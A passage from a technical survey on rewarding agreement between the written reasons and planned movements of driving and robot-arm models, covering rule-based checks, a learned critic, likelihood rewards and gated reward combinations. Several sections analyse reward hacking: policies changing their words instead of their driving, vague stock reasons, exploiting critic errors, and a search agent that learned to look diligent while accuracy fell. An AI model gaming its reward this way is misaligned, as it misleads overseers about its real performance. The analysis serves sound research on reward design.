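4. The reward is 1 if both match and 0 otherwise. Text in which the parser finds no decision from NVIDIA's closed list also gets 0.

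Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a crossing 30 metres away. Its plan slows to 4 metres per second over 3 seconds, then holds that speed in a straight line. The deceleration is (10 − 4)/3 = 2 metres per second squared, which we can take to count as "gentle decelerate". The same plan gets these rewards with different texts:

| Text | Speed matches | Steering matches | Reward |
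|---|---|---|---|
| "Maintain speed and keep lane, the crossing is clear" | No | Yes | 0 |
| "Slow down for the pedestrian and keep lane" | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| "Slow down for the pedestrian and move left" | Yes | No | 0 |
| "Watch out for the pedestrian" | No decision found | No decision found | 0 |
| "Slow down for the cyclist and keep lane" | Yes | Yes | 1 |

The last text earns full marks even if there is no cyclist, because the rules compare only the behaviour and ignore the cause.

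The rules must also specify which part of the plan counts. This car maintains its speed from the third second onwards, so a rule that accepted a match anywhere in the sequence would pass the first text too. The rules also have to match a single steering decision to a pattern of several meta-actions. A change to the left lane, for example, consists of steering left, steering briefly right to straighten up, and then going straight.

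Meta-actions are coarse, so a plan that slows only from 10 to 8 metres per second in 3 seconds could also count as "gentle decelerate" and earn the same reward for "slow down for the pedestrian". Both cars would drive over the crossing within the plan's six seconds, one at 4 metres per second and the other at 8. The agreement reward doesn't measure whether the car slowed enough, so the movement reward has to cover that.

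NVIDIA gives two examples of what the reward corrected. At a stop sign, the model wrote that it would slow down, stop and then accelerate. Before reinforcement learning, its planned path stopped partway and never resumed, but afterwards it completed the sequence. In the other example, the model's written plan was to follow the car ahead and keep the lane, but the model before reinforcement learning changed lanes.

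These gains may not fully carry over to the road. NVIDIA applies reinforcement learning to the trajectory tokens that the language model produces, so that the reward can adjust text and movement together. In the vehicle, the action expert generates the path instead and may not fully follow the text, so a developer should measure agreement again on its output.

*DriveMA* (2026) describes a similar reward for a driving model that declares a meta-action before planning its path. After supervised fine-tuning, the declaration and path agreed in 91.31% of cases, but the model could still declare a right turn and then plan a nearly straight path that stopped too early. Agreement was 88.50% after reinforcement learning that rewarded movement alone, and 98.80% when a reward for agreement was added.

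### Agreement as the only reward

NVIDIA used agreement alongside other rewards. In *WorkDrive*, the project on roadworks, Jiang and colleagues used it alone, which makes its effect easier to isolate. Their model writes a reason, declares one of five steering meta-actions, and then plans a path of 15 points, 0.4 seconds apart, in the camera image. The reward is a product:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{agreement}}$$

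The format score is 1 if the reason, the meta-action and the path all appear in the right order, and 0 otherwise. A badly formatted answer therefore gets no reward, however well its parts agree.

For the agreement score, a program calculates the average curvature of the path:

$$\bar{\kappa} = \text{mean}\left(\frac{v_i \times v_{i+1}}{|v_i|\,|v_{i+1}|}\right)$$

Here $v_i$ is the step from one point to the next, and each term is the sine of the angle between two successive steps. Positive values mean a turn to the right. An average with an absolute value below 0.03, or about 1.7 degrees per step, counts as "go straight". Absolute values from 0.03 to 0.08 count as "steer", and larger ones count as "sharp steer". The score is 1 for an exact match, 0.5 if the direction is right but the strength is wrong, and 0 otherwise. If the stated action is "steer left", a path with an average of −0.05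 scores 1, one with −0.10 scores 0.5, and one with −0.01 scores 0.

Training with GRPO used four rollouts per scene and no penalty for drifting from the SFT model. These are the results on 2,032 test samples, with errors in pixels:

| Measure | After SFT | After agreement training |
|---|---|---|
| Declared steering matches the path | 80.2% | 100.0% |
| Average error, first 5 points | 0.72 | 0.74 |
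| Average error, first 10 points | 3.52 | 3.64 |
| Average error, all 15 points | 11.01 | 10.68 |
| Error at the last point | 38.35 | 35.87 |
| Paths that hit an obstacle | 11.49% | 7.03% |

The 100% figure is the least informative, because the test uses the same rule as the reward. The path errors and collisions are better evidence, because the model was not directly rewarded for improving them. The path became slightly less accurate in the first four seconds and more accurate towards the end. The collision rate fell by 39%, the largest drop among four ways of preparing the reference reasons used in training. With the other three, it fell by 10% to 27%.

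Before this training, most mismatches were straight paths that came after a declaration to steer left or right. Jiang and colleagues argue that when the declared intention is correct, making the path follow it also improves the path. That would explain why no separate movement reward was needed here. It also means the method depends on SFT having already taught the model to choose the correct direction.

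The check is narrower than NVIDIA's. It covers only steering, so a model could write that it is slowing for a worker and drive on at full speed without being penalised. It also compares the path with the declared meta-action, not with the reason, so a model that writes "barrier on the right", declares "steer right" and steers right gets a full score. Averaging the curvature can also hide manoeuvres. The left and right turns of a swerve around a cone largely cancel out, so the path may count as straight.

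### Rewarding a reason for predicting the action

Rule-based agreement needs a closed list of decisions and a parser. A different approach is to score a reason by how much it helps a model predict the expert's action. If $C$ is the context, $Z$ the reason and $A$ the expert's action, the gain is

$$\log p(A \mid C, Z) - \log p(A \mid C)$$

which is positive if the reason makes the action more probable.

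Ganai and colleagues use this idea to choose training examples, not to compute a reward in reinforcement learning. For robot arms, they start with seven kinds of text, including a plan, a list of visible objects, a short movement label and a justification of that movement. They drop some kinds at random to create many combinations, select among them using the weights described earlier, and retrain the model on the selection.

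On LIBERO-90, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the robot succeeded 75.9% of the time without text, 78.6% with all seven kinds of text and 79.5% with the selected text, which was half as long. On a physical arm, the shorter text cut the time per step from more than five seconds to about three. This helped because slow generation often caused the arm to drop objects it had grasped. The method also discards some irrelevant text. When the team added descriptions of the weather to the reasoning for legged robots, the method kept them in about 37% of the selected examples, less often than any other kind of text.

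However, the easiest way to make an action predictable is to name it. Suppose a model gives braking a probability of 0.6 from the scene alone:

| Reason | Probability of braking | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| "The van hides the kerb" | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| "Slow down" | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| "Slow down because the van hides the kerb" | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| "Slow down because of the cyclist" | 0.98 | 0.49 |

If the text names the action, adding a cause does not raise the reward when the cause is true or lower it when the cause is false. Text that only names the action earns a higher reward than the only text that gives a cause without naming the action.

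This preference shows in the selection for the simulated robot arms, which favoured short movement labels and removed many of the justifications. Ganai and colleagues describe those justifications as redundant. The labels suit an operator who wants to know what the arm will do next, but an engineer who wants to know why it moved needs the justifications. The weights include a partial safeguard, since they mark down text that the model would propose only after being given the action. "Slow down" still passes whenever the scene already makes slowing likely. The idea has done worse as a reinforcement-learning reward. Foutter and colleagues tried a version that left their driving policy less consistent than it was after supervised fine-tuning.

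### Checking the plan at run time

Developers can also leave the policy unchanged and check its actions before the robot carries them out. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this for a robot arm that writes a plan for each stage of a task. The plan was usually right, but the arm did not always follow it. For example, the plan might be to pick up the soup, but the arm would grasp the cream cheese.

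The method keeps the written plan fixed and samples up to ten action sequences for it. Parallel copies of the simulator run each sequence up to the point where the model would write its next plan. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, then receives the first image of the episode, the predicted final image and the plan, and judges whether the outcome fulfils the plan. The robot executes the first sequence that passes.

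On ten familiar LIBERO tasks, the arm succeeded 94–97% of the time, depending on its training data, and Wu and colleagues report an 8% improvement from checking. The benefit was larger in unfamiliar conditions. On tasks that combined known skills in new ways, going from one candidate to ten raised success by 15%. With a new background and camera viewpoint, the arm succeeded only 45% of the time, but this was over 17% better than the next-best method.

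All these results come from simulation, where a copy of the simulator predicts the outcome almost perfectly. A physical robot would need a learned model of the world or a detailed digital replica, and errors in the predictions would carry over to the check. GPT-4o can also misjudge fine contact between gripper and object, or scenes where something blocks the view.

Sampling helps only if the policy sometimes gets the action right. If each sequence has a 30% chance of fulfilling the plan, the chance that at least one of ten independent samples does is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or 97%. If each has a 2% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 18%.

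The check also takes time. With ten candidates, inference took 347 milliseconds, mostly because of the queries to GPT-4o. A car at 10 metres per second travels about 3.5 metres in that time. Alpamayo-R1 produces its reason and path in 99 milliseconds, just within the 100-millisecond limit that NVIDIA describes as usual for real-time driving. A similar check would therefore have to be much faster for use in a car.

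A run-time check doesn't update the policy's parameters, so unlike a training reward, it can't train the policy to write plans that are easier to fulfil. Its value still depends on whether the plan is correct. In tests with the smallest training set, the written plans for familiar tasks were always correct, so making the arm follow them could only help. If a plan names the wrong object, the check makes the robot more likely to pick up that object.

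### Changing the words instead of the movement

In training, a policy can reach agreement by changing either its movement or its text. Suppose a pedestrian is on the crossing, and the policy makes eight attempts:

| Attempts | Text | Movement | Reward | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Slow down" | Slows down | 1 | +0.5 |
| 4 | "Slow down" | Drives on | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | "Maintain speed" | Drives on | 1 | +0.5 |

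When the policy writes "slow down", this reward favours slowing. But the advantages of all the attempts with that text sum to −1.5, compared with +1.5 for "maintain speed", so training also makes the correct text rarer. In three of the four reinforced attempts, the vehicle keeps driving towards the pedestrian, and these attempts receive the full reward because the movement matches the text.

This outcome isn't inevitable. Trajectory error fell when NVIDIA added the agreement reward to its judge's score, so training must also have improved some of the movements. The judge would have penalised a change from "slow down" to "maintain speed" if the reference said to slow down, but nothing penalises that change directly when agreement is the only reward.

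Where the trajectory consists of tokens, a developer could apply the agreement reward only to those tokens and not to the text. The policy could then earn the reward only by changing its movement. But this pulls the movement towards the text even when the text is wrong. If the car would have braked for the pedestrian but its text was "crossing clear, maintain speed", training would teach it not to brake.

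Even perfect agreement does not show that the movement depends on the text. *VLADriveBench* (2026) tests for this dependence by replacing the text in Alpamayo-R1 and in Alpamayo 1.5, whose training included reinforcement learning for agreement.

### Vague and stock reasons

Some texts match more movements than others. Suppose that in dense traffic, 50% of a policy's plans maintain speed, 30% slow gently, 15% accelerate gently and 5% brake hard. "Maintain speed" matches half of the plans. "Follow the car ahead" could match all of them, because following may require any of these movements. If the rules accept that text for all four movements, the policy can earn the full reward by writing it every time, without learning to predict or control its own movement.

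Alpamayo-R1 uses a closed list of decisions and gives a score of 0 to anything else. This removes the vaguest texts, such as "Be cautious", which contains no decision. However, a sensible but unusual plan, such as creeping forward to see past a van, also scores 0 if it isn't on the list. The policy then learns to describe such a movement as something more ordinary, or to avoid it.

The list can also give priority to more specific entries. Foutter and colleagues' instructions for labelling reference reasons put the speed decisions in order and require the first one that applies. Holding a set speed comes after all the more specific decisions. A parser could enforce the same order during training, but it would need information about the scene, so the check would no longer be a simple comparison of text and path.

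Another remedy is to require some specific detail, such as a target speed. "Slow to 4 metres per second for the pedestrian" matches far fewer plans than "slow down", and a program can check the number. But the added text takes time to generate. Alpamayo-R1 needs 70 milliseconds for 40 tokens, so ten more would add about 18 milliseconds and take it past the 100-millisecond limit. Requiring details may also lead the policy to invent them. An agreement check would catch a stated speed that differs from the planned one, but it wouldn't detect that the policy had made up the pedestrian.

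A developer could instead reduce the reward for texts that match many plans, for example by subtracting the share of all plans that the text would match. In the traffic example, "follow the car ahead" would then earn 0, "maintain speed" 0.5 and "brake hard" 0.95. This removes the advantage of stock phrases, but it also rewards unusual movements, so a car could earn more by braking hard and announcing it than by continuing smoothly with the traffic.

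## Checking every link from scene to movement

An agreement reward gives full marks to a car that writes "slow down for the cyclist" and slows down, even on an empty road. Pinocchio, the critic that Foutter and colleagues built in July 2026, also checks the text that leads up to the decision. Their planner describes the scene, justifies its next move, declares a meta-action and then plans 24 positions covering the next six seconds. Pinocchio scores five links among the camera image, the three pieces of text and the trajectory. Each can break separately, as when a pedestrian is on the crossing and the car approaches at 10 metres per second:

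| Link | Example of a break |
|---|---|
| Image to description | The text describes an empty crossing |
| Description to justification | The text describes an empty crossing, then justifies slowing for a pedestrian |
| Justification to meta-action | The justification gives the pedestrian priority, but the meta-action is to hold the set speed |
| Meta-action to trajectory | The meta-action is "yield", but the path continues at 10 metres per second |
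| Justification to trajectory | The justification is that the car must stop, but the path slows only to 8 metres per second |

The last link is needed because meta-actions are coarse. Slowing to 8 metres per second might count as "yield", but it contradicts a sentence about stopping.

### The objective

Foutter and colleagues start from a constrained problem: minimise the trajectory error while keeping each link intact in nearly every rollout. No simple program can decide whether a sentence follows from an image, so they replace the true answer with the critic's estimate $c(u,v)$, the probability that part $v$ is consistent with part $u$. They then turn the constraints into penalties:

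$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[-\text{ADE}(a, a^\star) + \sum_{(u,v)} \lambda_{u,v}\,\log c(u,v)\Big]$$

Here $a^\star$ is the expert's trajectory, ADE is the average displacement error between the two paths in metres, and the sum runs over the five links. Each $\lambda$ is a weight, and all terms counted equally in the experiments. Another term adds 1 for correctly formatted output and subtracts 10 otherwise.

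The logarithm makes one broken link expensive:

| Critic's probabilities for the five links | Average | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.26 |
| Four at 0.95, one at 0.05 | 0.77 | −3.20 |
| Three at 0.95, two at 0.05 | 0.59 | −6.15 |
| All 0.60 | 0.60 | −2.55 |

A reward based on the average would score the trace with one broken link higher than the trace with five doubtful ones. The sum of logarithms reverses that order. With equal weights, breaking one link lowers the reward as much as adding 2.9 metres of trajectory error. Raising a link from 0.90 to 0.95 increases the reward only as much as reducing the error by about 5 centimetres.

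A path that contradicts the text will often break both links that end in the trajectory, so the reward penalises that fault twice. The critic's mistakes carry the same weight. If Pinocchio wrongly gives a correct description a probability of 0.05, the rollout loses as much reward as if the car had planned a path 2.9 metres worse. Foutter and colleagues also kept the critic fixed during training and did not penalise drift from the SFT model, so nothing in the reward would discourage text that exploited an error in the critic.

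### How Foutter and colleagues built the critic

The critic's training data consists of 40,000 traces, with 10,000 from each of four sources:

- reference traces that Google's Gemini model wrote for recorded drives, which the planner had not trained on;
- traces that the planner produced itself after SFT;
- traces with one part, such as the description or the path, swapped in from another scene;
- traces in which Gemini rewrote one part to break a particular link.

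In the rewritten traces, Gemini is instructed to include errors that a keyword search would miss. It might, for example, turn a crossing vehicle into a parked one, which removes the reason for yielding.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled every link as consistent or inconsistent, using the camera image, an overhead plot of the path and a graph of the car's speed. Four people independently judged 100 of the traces to check these labels. The team then trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, to reproduce Gemini's labels one link at a time.

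| Link | Gemini agrees with the human majority | Cohen's kappa | Pinocchio's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image to description | 87% | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Description to justification | 87% | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Justification to meta-action | 95% | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Meta-action to trajectory | 88% | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Justification to trajectory | 88% | 0.74 | 0.90 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On the link from description to justification, 87% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.52, because chance would have produced about 72%. The percentages leave out 5 to 10 traces per link on which the annotators split two against two, and those were probably the hardest to judge.

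Balanced accuracy is the average of the critic's accuracy on consistent links and its accuracy on inconsistent ones, so a critic that passed every link would score 0.5. Pinocchio scores 0.87 overall, measured against Gemini's labels on 250 held-out examples. These labels are not human judgements, so Pinocchio has Gemini's errors as well as its own.

The labelling instructions leave two gaps. One is in the link from description to justification, where Gemini is told to compare the justification with the camera image and ignore the description. If the image shows a pedestrian on a marked crossing, the description "a straight road with a marked crossing" and the justification "the pedestrian on the crossing has priority" both pass, even though the description doesn't mention a pedestrian. These labels therefore test grounding a second time and don't check whether the justification follows from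 the description.

The other gap is that a justification counts as consistent with any trajectory if it makes no specific claim about movement. For example, "the crossing calls for care" passes whether the car stops or drives on. The declared meta-action must still match the path, which limits the problem, but a planner could keep its score on the last link from falling by writing vaguer justifications.

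### Better paths without better reasons

If better driving reliably came with better reasons, a simpler reward for the trajectory alone would be enough. Foutter and colleagues tested this idea on 200 scenes by comparing an Alpamayo model before and after reinforcement learning. Both versions received the same inputs, with no route instruction. The scenes were annotated and sorted into six groups according to whether the reason had changed and whether it had improved. In one group, a poor explanation had been replaced by an equally poor one. The team then measured sideways and forward errors separately.

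The path sometimes improved where the reason had not, so a falling trajectory error is weak evidence that a model's explanations have improved.

The team's own planner provides a much larger test. Starting from one SFT checkpoint, they trained versions with different rewards on about 100,000 driving scenes from the United States, using GRPO with 16 rollouts per scene. They then tested each version on about 20,000 recorded scenes from Germany, with Gemini judging the links:

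| Reward | ADE | All links hold | Image to description | Description to justification | Meta-action to trajectory | Justification to trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 68.5% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| Trajectory error only | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 72.7% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Reference-based judge | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 89.9% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 86.4% | 82.5% | 71.1% |
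| Likelihood, compared with no reason | 5.55 m | 25.0% | 45.7% | 67.5% | 51.6% | 38.0% |
| Likelihood, compared with other reasons | 4.20 m | 43.9% | 55.6% | 75.5% | 73.4% | 58.3% |

The link from justification to meta-action, left out of the table, held in at least 95% of cases for every version.

Rewarding only the trajectory, not the text, raised full consistency by almost 16 percentage points. Most of the gain came from the two links that end in the trajectory, which means the trajectories fit the text better. The share of descriptions that matched the image rose by less than 4 points.

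The reference-based judge is an untrained copy of Qwen3-VL-4B with the 0-to-5 rubric from Alpamayo-R1. Unlike the judge in Alpamayo-R1, it receives the planned and reference trajectories as well as the text. It did better than Pinocchio on the two links that depend on what is in the scene, which Foutter and colleagues point out are the links where Pinocchio is least accurate. The reference may also help, since it describes what is in the scene, while Pinocchio has to infer this from the image.

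Pinocchio did better on both links to the trajectory, and its planner had the highest share of fully consistent outputs, though 39% still had at least one broken link. Its trajectory error was about 15 centimetres, or 4%, higher than with the trajectory reward alone.

### How secure is the ranking?

The 18-point lead over the trajectory reward is large. The 3.9-point lead over the reference-based judge is less certain, and it shrank to 2.4 points on about 15,000 scenes from the United States. With this many scenes, random variation in which scenes were chosen could explain only about one point of either gap. Random variation in training could explain more, because two runs with the same reward can produce different policies.

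In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a language model to decide when to speak in a group conversation. They trained it with the same reward from three random starting points and found more variation between those runs than between different rewards. Their task is far from driving, but in any comparison of rewards, small differences could likewise come from the random starting points.

The choice of judge also favours Pinocchio. Gemini's verdicts trained the critic, the critic's scores trained the planner, and Gemini's verdicts then measured the result. The reference-based judge was not trained on Gemini's verdicts. If Gemini tends to overlook a kind of error, Pinocchio will have learned to miss it too, and the final evaluation will not penalise the planner for making it. The human check does not rule this out, because its 100 traces date from before reinforcement learning. To test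 for it, people would need to judge a sample of each trained planner's outputs.

### Rewards based on likelihood

Two of the rewards in the comparison use neither a critic nor a judge. They ask whether the planner's reason $z$ makes its own trajectory $\hat a$ more probable, given the observation $o$. The simpler version compares the trajectory's probability with and without the reason:

$$r = \tanh\!\big(10\,[\log p(\hat a \mid o, z) - \log p(\hat a \mid o)]\big)$$

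The function $\tanh$ keeps the result between −1 and 1. The other version replaces the reason with five reasons $\tilde z^{(k)}$ from other examples that declare a different meta-action:

$$r = \tanh\!\Big(10\,\big[\bar p(\hat a \mid o, z) - \tfrac{1}{5}\textstyle\sum_{k}\bar p(\hat a \mid o, \tilde z^{(k)})\big]\Big)$$

where $\bar p$ is the typical probability per waypoint, calculated as a geometric mean. Both versions also reduced the trajectory error after SFT, so training probably included a trajectory term that the formulas leave out.

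The simpler version lowered full consistency from 27.7% to 25.0%. The reward was meant to tie the path to the text, but the share of paths that matched their meta-action fell most, from 60.1% to 51.6%. The formula suggests several reasons for this.

The reward does not check the text or the path against the scene or the expert's trajectory, so a planner that writes "the crossing is clear" and then confidently drives at a pedestrian can earn the full reward.

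The formula also saturates because it adds up the logarithms over all 24 waypoints, so even a small effect on each produces a large total. A reason that raises the total by 0.3 gets a reward of $\tanh(3) = 0.995$, and one that raises it by 3 gets 1.000. If all 16 rollouts score close to 1, GRPO has almost no differences to learn from. Mendi and Bent had the same problem with measures of this type. Their model's decision had a probability near one whether its reasoning was present, absent or corrupted.

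Finally, comparing the path's probability with and without a reason may reward the mere presence of text. SFT trains the planner to produce a path after a reason. An input with no reason is therefore unlike the SFT examples, and adding almost any text could make the path more probable.

Wang's *Reward Design for Reinforcement-Learning Fine-Tuning of Navigation Policies*, a Stanford course report, shows how large such effects can be in a planner with the same output format. One of the rewards relied on a small network that estimated how probable the expert's path was. The network's predicted paths were off by about 6.5 metres when the planner had written no reason, as in the network's training, and by 31 metres when the planner had written one. The resulting reward, about −1,390, measured how unfamiliar the input was rather than the quality of the reason. Wang concludes that this was not a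 fair test of the idea, partly because the training runs were so short that the planner hardly changed.

Comparing the reason with other reasons avoids the unfamiliar input. Full consistency was nearly the same as with the trajectory reward alone (43.9% against 43.4%). But this reward is meant to make the path depend on the text, which consistency doesn't measure. The planner might have come to depend more on its reasons without any change in the table.

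Mendi and Bent measured dependence directly. They gave their model a 30% bonus for a correct decision if cutting its reasoning short would have changed that decision. Dependence on the reasoning did not increase. Replacing the removed reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed more decisions than cutting it, so the original test had mostly detected a disruption of the usual format. A model could receive the bonus if its decisions depended on having some text in that place, whatever the text contained.

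### Hazards added to real scenes

Foutter and colleagues expected consistent reasoning to help most in rare, dangerous situations. They took 66 of the German scenes and used Gemini to add one hazard to each front-camera image, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle driving against traffic or a fallen cyclist. Gemini then compared each model's output for the original and edited scenes, without being given a description of the hazard. It scored the text, the path and the match between them from 0 to 2, and only a score of 2 counted as a success.

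The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Model | Text recognises the hazard | Path responds to it | Text, path and hazard fit together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner trained with Pinocchio | 12 of 66 | 21 of 66 | 5 of 66 |
| Planner trained on trajectory error | 11 of 66 | 16 of 66 | 3 of 66 |
| Planner trained with the reference-based judge | 6 of 66 | 14 of 66 | 3 of 66 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 11 of 65 | 10 of 65 | 3 of 65 |

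(Alpamayo's percentages fit a total of 65 scenes but not 66.)

The paper's abstract presents the last column as a 1.6-fold improvement over a state-of-the-art policy, based on success rates of 7.6% and 4.6%, or five scenes against three. If the eight successes had been split at random between the two models, Pinocchio's planner would have had five or more of them over a third of the time. One different verdict from Gemini would have changed the ratio to 1.3 or 2.

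The difference in paths is more convincing, at 21 scenes against 10, but Alpamayo 1.5 also differs from the planner in size, training data and cameras, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. Alpamayo normally takes images from several cameras, and editing only the front view may put it at a disadvantage. The planner trained on trajectory error is a better control. In that comparison the difference is 21 scenes against 16, which could easily be due to chance.

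All four models failed the strictest test in more than 90% of scenes. None had trained on edited images, and Foutter and colleagues treat the results as a sign of direction, not a measure of driving ability. The scenes are also recordings, so the test ends with a planned path and can't show whether the car would have avoided the hazard. Testing that requires a closed-loop simulator, which the team names as the next step.

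Pinocchio's planner plotted a proper response to the hazard in 21 scenes, but properly recognised the hazard in its text in only 12. So in at least nine scenes, the car appears to have reacted to something in the image that its text missed or described poorly.

### Checking fewer links with rules

Some links can be checked without a learned critic. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) describes a driving model that writes its reasoning in fixed slots. A program extracts the verbs that state an intention, compares them with the final meta-action and penalises contradictions. Its results are repeatable and unaffected by how fluent the writing is, but it covers only the phrases and traffic situations in its rules. It also checks the link that was already strongest in Foutter and colleagues' planner, where the justification matched the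 meta-action 95% of the time after SFT.

For robot arms, the closest counterpart to Pinocchio is a run-time check by Wu and colleagues, which covers only the link from the written plan to its physical outcome. Their simulated arm carries out an action only if the predicted result fulfils its plan. They found that most failures came from the action rather than the plan. They chose to select actions at run time partly because the physical outcome is hard to optimise directly, as training cannot trace an error back through the movement of real objects. Reinforcement learning with a critic would avoid this problem because it needs only a score for each attempt. If most robots fail in the same way, the critic should concentrate on the link from plan to outcome, though it would also need to check the earlier links for a robot that often misidentifies objects.

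Neither a critic nor a rule-based reward guarantees anything after training. *Commit2Drive* (2026) observes that rewards encourage a model's words and actions to agree, but that guarantees come mainly from rule-based components outside the model.

### Consistent without being faithful

Under Foutter and colleagues' assumptions, a mechanistically faithful policy passes all five checks. But a policy can also pass them without being faithful, because one hidden cause can produce both the text and the movement. Suppose the network settles on "yield" as soon as it processes the image of the pedestrian. It then uses that hidden decision twice, once to write the reason and once to plan the path:

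$$\text{image} \rightarrow \text{hidden decision} \rightarrow \text{text}, \qquad \text{hidden decision} \rightarrow \text{trajectory}$$

The description is true, the justification fits it, the meta-action is "yield" and the car brakes. All five links hold, and if Pinocchio gives each a probability of 0.95, their log-probabilities sum to −0.26. A policy that brakes because of what it has written receives the same score, so the reward does not lead GRPO to favour the faithful policy over the unfaithful one. Even a perfect critic would give both policies the maximum score of zero.

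The direct route is also the easier one for a network to learn when the text adds little. In Wang's planner, the reason made up about 5% of the text and image tokens in the input and output combined, and it mostly named a manoeuvre without giving any geometry. On 336 scenes where the planner produced a full path both with and without a reason, the average error was 6.840 metres with it and 6.841 metres without. The paths may still have differed, but there is no sign that the reasons improved them.

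An experiment on AutoVLA, a driving model that writes its reasoning before its path, tests more directly whether the path depends on the reasoning or only agrees with it. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* reports that when AutoVLA's text announced a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes, so a check of direction would have passed 93% of them. The researchers then replaced the stated decision with one from another scene that called for a different manoeuvre. On average, this moved the path only 1.2 centimetres more than a harmless rewording did, whereas blanking the cameras moved it 2.37 metres.

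## Combining the rewards and training on them

The scores described so far give each rollout at least one number for the movement, one for the reason and one for the agreement between them. GRPO needs a single number per rollout, so the developer has to combine these scores. The method used determines whether a well-written reason can make up for bad driving.

### What each reward added in Alpamayo-R1

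NVIDIA compared three combinations on a version of Alpamayo-R1 with half a billion parameters, starting each time from the same SFT model. The team sampled six rollouts for each test scene and measured the most probable one:

| Rewards used | ADE | Reasoning score (0–5) | Agreement | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reasoning | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
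| Reasoning and agreement | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, agreement and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

These errors are larger than the ones given earlier for Alpamayo-R1 because the earlier figures took the best of six paths.

With the reasoning reward alone, the text improved but matched the movement less closely. *Alpamayo-R1* attributes this to fluent explanations that fail to translate into coherent actions. Close encounters still fell, from 6.9% to 5.8%, and the paper does not explain why. The model may have written the correct decision in more scenes and followed it in some of them. The drop could also be due to chance, since the table gives no error ranges.

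Adding the agreement reward produced the lowest ADE of the four. The judge rewards text that matches the expert's decision, and the agreement reward makes the path match the text. Together they could bring the path closer to the expert's, even though neither reward compares the two paths.

Higher agreement alone did not improve safety. Agreement rose from 0.53 to 0.85, but close encounters also rose, from 5.8% to 6.2%. A path can match "slow down" and still pass too close to a pedestrian. The safety reward, which penalises unsafe or implausible paths, reduced close encounters to 3.7%. It also raised ADE by 0.02 metres and lowered the reasoning score by 0.1 points and agreement by 0.02.

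The comparison has no run with the safety reward alone, so it cannot show whether the text rewards contributed to the 3.7%. Some of the agreement might also have arisen without the text rewards, since Foutter and colleagues' planner became more consistent even when they rewarded only its trajectory.

### Four attempts at one crossing

Suppose a pedestrian is on the crossing and the policy produces four rollouts:

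- **A** brakes and gives a good reason.
- **B** brakes, but its text is poor and contains no decision that the parser recognises.
- **C** does not brake, but writes a perfect reason for braking.
- **D** does not brake, and its text matches what it does.

The table gives their scores and the advantages that follow from three ways of combining them:

| | Reason score | Agreement | Action | Advantage: reason only | Advantage: equal sum | Advantage: gated |
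|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | +0.35 | +1.35 | +1.25 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| C | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | +0.35 | −0.65 | −0.75 |
| D | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.75 |

Training on the reason score alone reinforces C, which drives at the pedestrian, as strongly as A. Using an equally weighted sum of the rewards corrects that, but it still discourages B, which brakes correctly. B's total of 1.4 is below the group's mean of 1.65 because B loses more on its text than it gains from braking.

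The last column uses a gate, meaning that the text earns nothing unless the action is right:

$$r = \text{action} \times (1 + \text{reason} \times \text{agreement})$$

The rewards are then 2, 1, 0 and 0. Both braking rollouts have positive advantages, and A's is larger because its text is also good.

A larger weight on the action can have a similar effect. If the action score has weight $w$ in the sum, B's advantage is $0.5w - 0.75$, which is positive once $w$ exceeds 1.5. To guarantee that every braking rollout outranks every rollout that drives on, $w$ must exceed 2, because the two text scores can total as much as 2.

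### The price of a gate

A gate has the same problem as the binary success reward for robots. If no rollout in a group brakes, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. A policy that brakes correctly in one attempt out of ten produces such a group 43% of the time with eight rollouts and 66% with four. The equal sum would still rank those rollouts, but it gives D a higher total than C, so training would favour text that says the vehicle will keep driving.

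The gate also gives C and D the same reward, although C's text would mislead a passenger and D's would not. B can still get a negative advantage in some groups, despite its correct braking. If the other three rollouts were all like A, the mean would be 1.75 and B's advantage would be −0.75.

The best-documented case for a gate comes from a language agent. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes training it to answer questions by searching for evidence. The reward was a weighted sum of a score for correctness, a score for grounding the answer in the retrieved passages, and penalties for excessive, repeated or malformed searches. The model learned to appear to research carefully without answering correctly. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

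Verma then multiplied the behaviour scores by a gate that opens with the correctness score $a$:

$$r = a + a\,\sigma(a) \times (\text{behaviour scores}), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

The multiplier $a\,\sigma(a)$ is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a perfect one. Verma reports that the exploitation stopped. In a later comparison, a version without the multiplier kept training but did worse, and a version rewarded only for correct answers collapsed by about step 600. So the extra scores were worth keeping, provided they depended on the main score.

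Verma prefers this gate to an all-or-nothing one partly because it keeps the reward differentiable. GRPO never differentiates the reward, so the benefit here is partial credit for nearly right answers. A driving score can also give partial credit. For example, a car that brakes late and stops just past the line could get an action score of 0.5, which opens the gate partway.

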